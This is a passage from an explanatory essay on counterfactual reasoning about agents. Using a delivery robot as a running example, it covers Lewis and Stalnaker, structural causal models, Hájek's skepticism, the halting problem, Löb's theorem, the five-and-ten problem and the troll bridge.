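| it would have been late | False | True | False | Indeterminate |
| either it would have been on time or it would have been late | True | True | False | True |
| it would have taken longer than 8 minutes | True | True | True | True |

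On Stalnaker's view, the third sentence is true although neither half is true. The philosopher Michael Schaffer, who criticises this treatment, calls it fairly radical because it gives conditionals a third status besides true and false. Accepting the principle may also have substantial consequences outside logic. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that it entails that physicalism is false and that no two things can have exactly the same qualities, and accepts both conclusions.

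An engineer does not need to settle this argument, since all parties agree about the last row, and about every row once the question names a route. But the engineer should know which convention a tool follows. If "would" means "in every case considered", the definition used for the robot so far, the tool follows Lewis's convention and returns "no" when asked whether the robot would have been on time. A reader who assumes conditional excluded middle will take this to mean that the robot would have been late.

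### "The lift or the corridor"

The robot had only two other routes, so "not the ramp" means "the lift or the corridor". People usually take a supposition with "or" to cover each possibility separately. For example, people who are told that the light would be on if the left or the right switch were up expect each switch to work by itself. On this reading, "if it had taken the lift or the corridor, it would have been on time" is false, because the corridor is too slow.

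Closest-world theories do not allow this inference in general. If the lift case is closer, the sentence is true regardless of what would have happened in the corridor. This seems right in some cases. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from McKay and van Inwagen, Spain would rather stay out of the Second World War but favours the Axis over the Allies. It may then be true that if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis. But it does not follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis.

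Wording can matter even when two suppositions are logically equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion with a light that is on only when two switches are in the same position. When both switches are up, people readily accept that the light would be off if switch A or switch B were down. They are much less willing to accept that it would be off if the switches were not both up, apparently because that wording makes them think of the case where both are down.

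The robot's assertions W and C raise the same problem. "If W or C had been missing, it would still have taken the ramp" sounds right, because deleting either one alone leaves the route unchanged. "If its knowledge base had not contained both W and C, it would still have taken the ramp" sounds doubtful, because the robot takes the corridor when both are missing. Listing the cases separately avoids the ambiguity.

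### Why a causal model gives one answer

Structural causal models avoid these disputes by allowing fewer kinds of supposition. An intervention sets a variable to a value, and "not the ramp" is not a value of *route*, so someone who wants an answer from the robot's model has to choose a specific route first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories of this type cover only simple suppositions and combinations joined by "and", and extending them to more complex ones remains an open task.

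After that, the model gives exactly one answer, provided that it is *acyclic*. This means that we can put the variables in an order in which each equation uses only background conditions and earlier variables. For the robot, the order is *route*, *minutes*, *success*. The argument for uniqueness goes through the list:

1. The first variable depends only on the background, which is fixed, so its equation gives it one value.
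2. Each later variable depends on the background and on variables that already have one value, so it gets one value too.
3. An intervention replaces an equation with a constant. A constant depends on nothing, so the same order still works and the first two steps apply to the altered model.

When *route* is set to the corridor, the only solution has *minutes* equal to 12 and *success* equal to no. Conditional excluded middle holds for every intervention in such a model because any statement about the model's variables is either true or false in the single solution.

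A model with a cycle can have several solutions or none. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door, and each goes through if and only if the other waits. The equations have two solutions, one for each robot going first. If instead the first robot does whatever the second does, while the second does the opposite of the first, the equations have no solution. Adding time removes the cycle. If each robot responds to what the other did a moment earlier, the starting positions determine everything that follows. A deterministic program has this structure when we write out its run step by step, because each state depends only on the previous state and the input.

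The uniqueness proof does not show that the model is correct. Two investigators can each get a single answer and still disagree, because one uses a single variable for the wet floor and the robot's record of it, while the other uses two. Conditions that neither can measure, such as hidden randomness in the environment, may also leave several models compatible with all the records. But the investigators can check in the code whether *route* depends on the floor or on the assertion W, which is an improvement over disagreeing about whether the lift world is closer than the corridor world, since they cannot settle that by inspecting the robot.

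### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, the philosopher Hájek goes much further than Lewis. He begins with a coin that nobody ever tosses and whose outcome, if tossed, would be truly a matter of chance. In his view, "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is false, because nothing settles how a chance process that never happened would have turned out.

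Loading the coin does not help. Suppose that heads has a chance of 0.999999 and that this is enough to make "it would land heads" true. If the coin were tossed 100 million times, then by the same reasoning each toss would land heads. If each toss would land heads, then all of them would, so the coin would never land tails. But the chance of no tails is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same standard the coin would land tails at least once, which is a contradiction. Hájek keeps the step that combines the tosses and rejects the assumption that a high chance is enough to make the counterfactual true.

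Quantum mechanics appears to give almost everything a tiny chance of failing, so a person who jumped might, with minute probability, not come down. Hájek concludes that "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, along with most of the counterfactuals people use. He argues that this is less shocking than it sounds because such sentences are still appropriate to assert.

Hájek argues that determinism does not make ordinary counterfactuals true, because their suppositions leave too much unspecified. If a thin glass has one tough spot on its base, "If something struck it, it would break" is false, since the blow might land on that spot. Likewise, "if I were to jump" covers an enormous number of exact starting conditions, and statistical mechanics implies that a few of them lead to bizarre results. Hájek compares such a supposition to a long list joined by "or", where a single item that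 doesn't lead to the stated result makes the whole claim false. For example, it is false that if we were in Rome, Naples, Venice or Baghdad, we would be in Italy.

His critics attack different steps of his argument. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) proposes that there are facts about what would have happened that nobody can observe and nothing else explains. In *Chances and Conditionals*, Mellor (2018) argues that chances do not make counterfactuals false, since a single event can have a chance even if hidden variables determine its result. A pseudo-random number generator shows how this could work. Its draws look like tosses of a fair coin to someone without the seed, but anyone with the seed can compute how an unused draw would have come out.

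Others say that the truth of these sentences depends on context, and that people ignore freak events in everyday conversation. Hájek replies that the chance of a freak event was there all along. Once people think about it, they feel they should take back what they said earlier, whereas someone who said "all the beer is in the fridge" at a party feels no need to take it back when the conversation turns to all the beer in the world.

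How much of this applies to the robot depends on the claim. "With R deleted and everything else in its state and input unchanged, the program would have selected the lift" describes one case exactly. Neither of Hájek's arguments applies to it, because the program involves no chance and the supposition leaves no detail unspecified. The arguments also don't apply to a proof that covers a stated range of inputs. Such a proof already meets his standard, since a single exception would refute it.

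However, Hájek's argument does apply to "The robot would have arrived in 9 minutes" if the claim is about the actual building, where the lift could have stuck or a memory error could have changed the stored route. The claim is true in the model, where the lift takes 9 minutes by definition. An investigator who wants to describe the building can include the uncertainty in the answer, for example by saying that the robot would have had a 99% chance of being on time if it had taken the lift. Hájek's argument allows such answers, because his reasoning about the coin also relies on claims about what the chances would have been.

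He also raises a difficulty for closest-world theories that affects searches for the smallest change. If the closest world determines what would have been the case, then "if I were at least 7 feet tall, I would be exactly 7 feet tall" seems true for anyone shorter. Similarly, a search correctly finds that the memory-exercise robot would have repeated the sequence at a frustration level of 0.7, but it does not follow that the level would have been 0.7 if the user had been less frustrated. The search locates the boundary of the decision and does not predict the user's frustration level. Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* objects on general grounds to both "most" and "similar" in "most similar world".

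### Facts that no general method can compute

A question can also have a definite answer that nobody is able to work out. Suppose an investigator changes an agent's input and asks whether it would ever have acted. If the agent is deterministic and the case is complete, then either it acts at some step or it runs forever without acting. But no general method gives the right answer for every program and every input. This is a form of Alan Turing's result of 1936 about whether programs halt, and the proof is short:

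1. Suppose that there were such a method, *H*. Given any program *p* and input *x*, *H*(*p*, *x*) always finishes and correctly returns "acts" or "never acts".
2. Write a program *D* that takes the text of a program *p* and computes *H*(*p*, *p*). If the result is "acts", *D* loops forever. If the result is "never acts", *D* acts at once.
3. Run *D* on its own text. If *H*(*D*, *D*) is "acts", *D* never acts. If it is "never acts", *D* acts.

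*H* is wrong about *D* either way, so no such method exists. Running the agent eventually gives the answer if the agent would have acted, but an agent that has done nothing after a week might still act the next day.

The result concerns methods that must work for all programs, but many programs are easy to analyze. The delivery robot checks at most three assertions and then moves. A real computer also has limited memory, which makes the question answerable in principle. If the input stays the same and the machine returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so running it for as many steps as it has states is enough. That is seldom practical, because even a kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

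A time limit makes the question manageable, because an investigator can find out whether the agent would have acted within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Judson and colleagues require the investigator to set a deadline for the decision, which provides such a limit. In most investigations the deadline excludes nothing important, because a delivery robot that takes far too long to choose a route has failed even if it would eventually have chosen one.

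### An agent that reasons about its own program

An agent that compares its options also has to ask counterfactual questions about its own decision before it acts. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes the resulting conflict. Let *f* be the agent's decision function and *x* its situation, and suppose that *f*(*x*) = *b*. To establish that *b* is best, the agent has to consider what would happen if *f*(*x*) = *c*, where *c* is a different option. But *f* is a fixed function, so *f*(*x*) = *c* is mathematically impossible, just as 2 + 2 = 5 is.

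Supposing an impossible action is harmless as long as the agent cannot tell which action is impossible. Problems arise when the agent knows its own program and reasons by proof. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent can prove that it will take one action, it can therefore prove that taking the other would earn a million dollars, and also that it would earn nothing. The closest-world analysis does not help, because the supposition holds in no possible world, and the standard theories count every conditional with an impossible supposition as true.

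The *five-and-ten problem* shows that this can lead to a bad choice. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows the rule for payment, which is that it gets whatever it takes, and it knows its own program:

1. Search all proofs up to a certain length for one that establishes a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*.
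2. If the search finds one, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The program looks sensible, because it settles for the $5 only on proof that this pays more. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. The culprit is this statement, which we can call *P*:

*P*: If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

Suppose a proof of *P* exists within the search limit. The search finds it, and the agent takes the $5. The agent gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is also true, but only because its "if" clause is false. So if *P* has such a proof, *P* is true.

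The agent knows its own program, so it can go through this reasoning too. It can therefore prove the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P*". This seems to fall short of proving *P*, since nobody has yet found a proof of *P*. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, closes the gap. Write □*P* for "*P* has a proof". For any theory that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, the theorem is:

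If the theory proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to its own provability. Logicians can construct *S* so that the theory proves it equivalent to □*S* → *P*, which means "if this sentence has a proof, then *P*".

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof. Then □*S* → *P* has a proof too, because it is equivalent to *S*.
2. If *S* has a proof, the theory can also verify that proof, so □*S* has a proof.
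3. Putting these two proofs together gives a proof of *P*. The theory can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
4. By assumption, the theory proves □*P* → *P*. It therefore proves □*S* → *P*.
5. But that is equivalent to *S*, so the theory proves *S*. It can verify this proof as well, so it proves □*S*.
6. From □*S* and □*S* → *P*, it proves *P*.

The theorem allows proofs of any length, but the agent only searches for proofs up to a length limit. If that limit is large enough, a bounded version of the theorem applies, so the agent finds a proof of *P* and takes the $5.

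The agent never proves anything false. *P* is true because the agent never takes the $10. The mistake is to use *P* as a guide to what the $10 would have paid. The proof also leads the agent to take the action that makes its conclusion true. A proof that the agent will take the $10 would have the opposite effect. The agent could derive from it that the $5 would pay a million dollars, and would then take the $5, making the proof's conclusion false.

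### Repairs and their difficulties

One proposal adds a rule that the agent applies first: if it finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once. Researchers compare this to playing chicken. Suppose *P* had a proof. The payment rules imply that taking the $10 pays $10, and together with *P* this proves that the agent will not take the $10. The new rule would then make the agent take it. So if the theory proves only truths, and the first search is long enough to find this extra step, *P* has no proof. The agent then compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10.

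However, other parts of the world may respond to the chicken rule. In an example known as the *troll bridge*, an agent earns 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "if the agent crosses, it loses 10 points". To cross in spite of this proof, the agent would need another proof that crossing earns more than 0. Together, the two would prove that the agent does not cross, which would trigger the chicken rule. The troll would then destroy the bridge, making the statement true. This argument shows that the statement is true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem it does have a proof, and the agent stays put. Yet if an engineer had steered the agent across, the chicken rule would not have caused the crossing, and the bridge would have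 held.

Another repair is to make the agent choose at random a small fraction of the time. Every action then has a nonzero probability, so the agent can estimate its consequences. This gives up determinism, or appears to. If the random numbers come from a seed in memory that the agent can read, it can again prove what it will do. The estimates may also mislead, because they describe what happens when the agent acts at random. For example, if a troll destroyed the bridge only when the agent crossed at random, the agent would learn never to cross on purpose.

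The agent could also treat its own action as an intervention, cutting the link between its program and its output as an investigator would. Causal decision theory works roughly like this, and Topper describes it as making the smallest changes to the agent's picture of the world. This gives the right answer in the example of the two notes, because the equation for payment still holds and taking the $10 note yields $10.

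Changing only one agent's choice in the calculation works less well when the same program runs in two places. Suppose that two delivery robots with identical programs and knowledge bases set off together and both take the ramp. The lift takes 9 minutes with one robot on board and 11 with both. If the calculation changes only one robot's route, the other stays on the ramp and the lift takes 9 minutes. But the two programs always give the same output, so if one robot chose the lift, the other would too, and both would be late.

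*Functional decision theory* changes the output of the decision function wherever it occurs, which gives 11 minutes. The objection is that there is no settled account of what else changes when a mathematical fact is different. Suppose the second robot comes from another manufacturer, and its program looks up routes in a table that agrees with the first robot's rule in every case. We can't tell from the code whether the table would also have been different if the first program had given a different output. Topper argues for judging decision theories by how well they perform. This may identify a useful convention, but different conventions could do well on different problems.

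Philosophers face the same difficulty over counterfactuals with impossible suppositions. Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which is impossible. Under the standard theories, it is true that if he had done so, he would have been a famous mathematician, and also true that he would have ended world hunger. Those who want only the first to be true can add *impossible worlds* to the theory and look for the closest one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is unclear what makes one impossible world closer than another. An agent would need to know this before it could use the method to choose a banknote.

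### Why an outside investigator avoids the problem

An investigator can know for certain that the agent took the $5 and still work out what taking the $10 would have paid. The intervention replaces the equation for the action with "take the $10". The altered model no longer requires the action to match the program's output, so supposing that the agent takes the $10 creates no contradiction. The equation for payment is unchanged and gives $10.

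The Löb argument also fails because it needs a loop in which finding a proof causes the action that makes the proof correct. The investigator's proof comes after the agent has acted, or at least doesn't affect what the agent does.

An investigator can still run into the empty "if" by forgetting to intervene. Suppose someone uses a verification tool to check whether the robot is on time in every case where its knowledge base contains W, C and R, its program is unchanged, its motors follow the program, and it takes the corridor. No such case exists, so the tool will confirm both that the robot is on time in every such case and that it is late in every such case. The investigator can avoid this by first checking that at least one case fits the description.

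The loop can return if the agent reads the investigator's conclusions before it chooses. Suppose the robot always takes the route that an adviser recommends. An adviser that reasons by proof and knows the robot will obey could recommend the corridor on the grounds that the ramp would be slower. The robot would then never take the ramp, so it would never show that the adviser was wrong.
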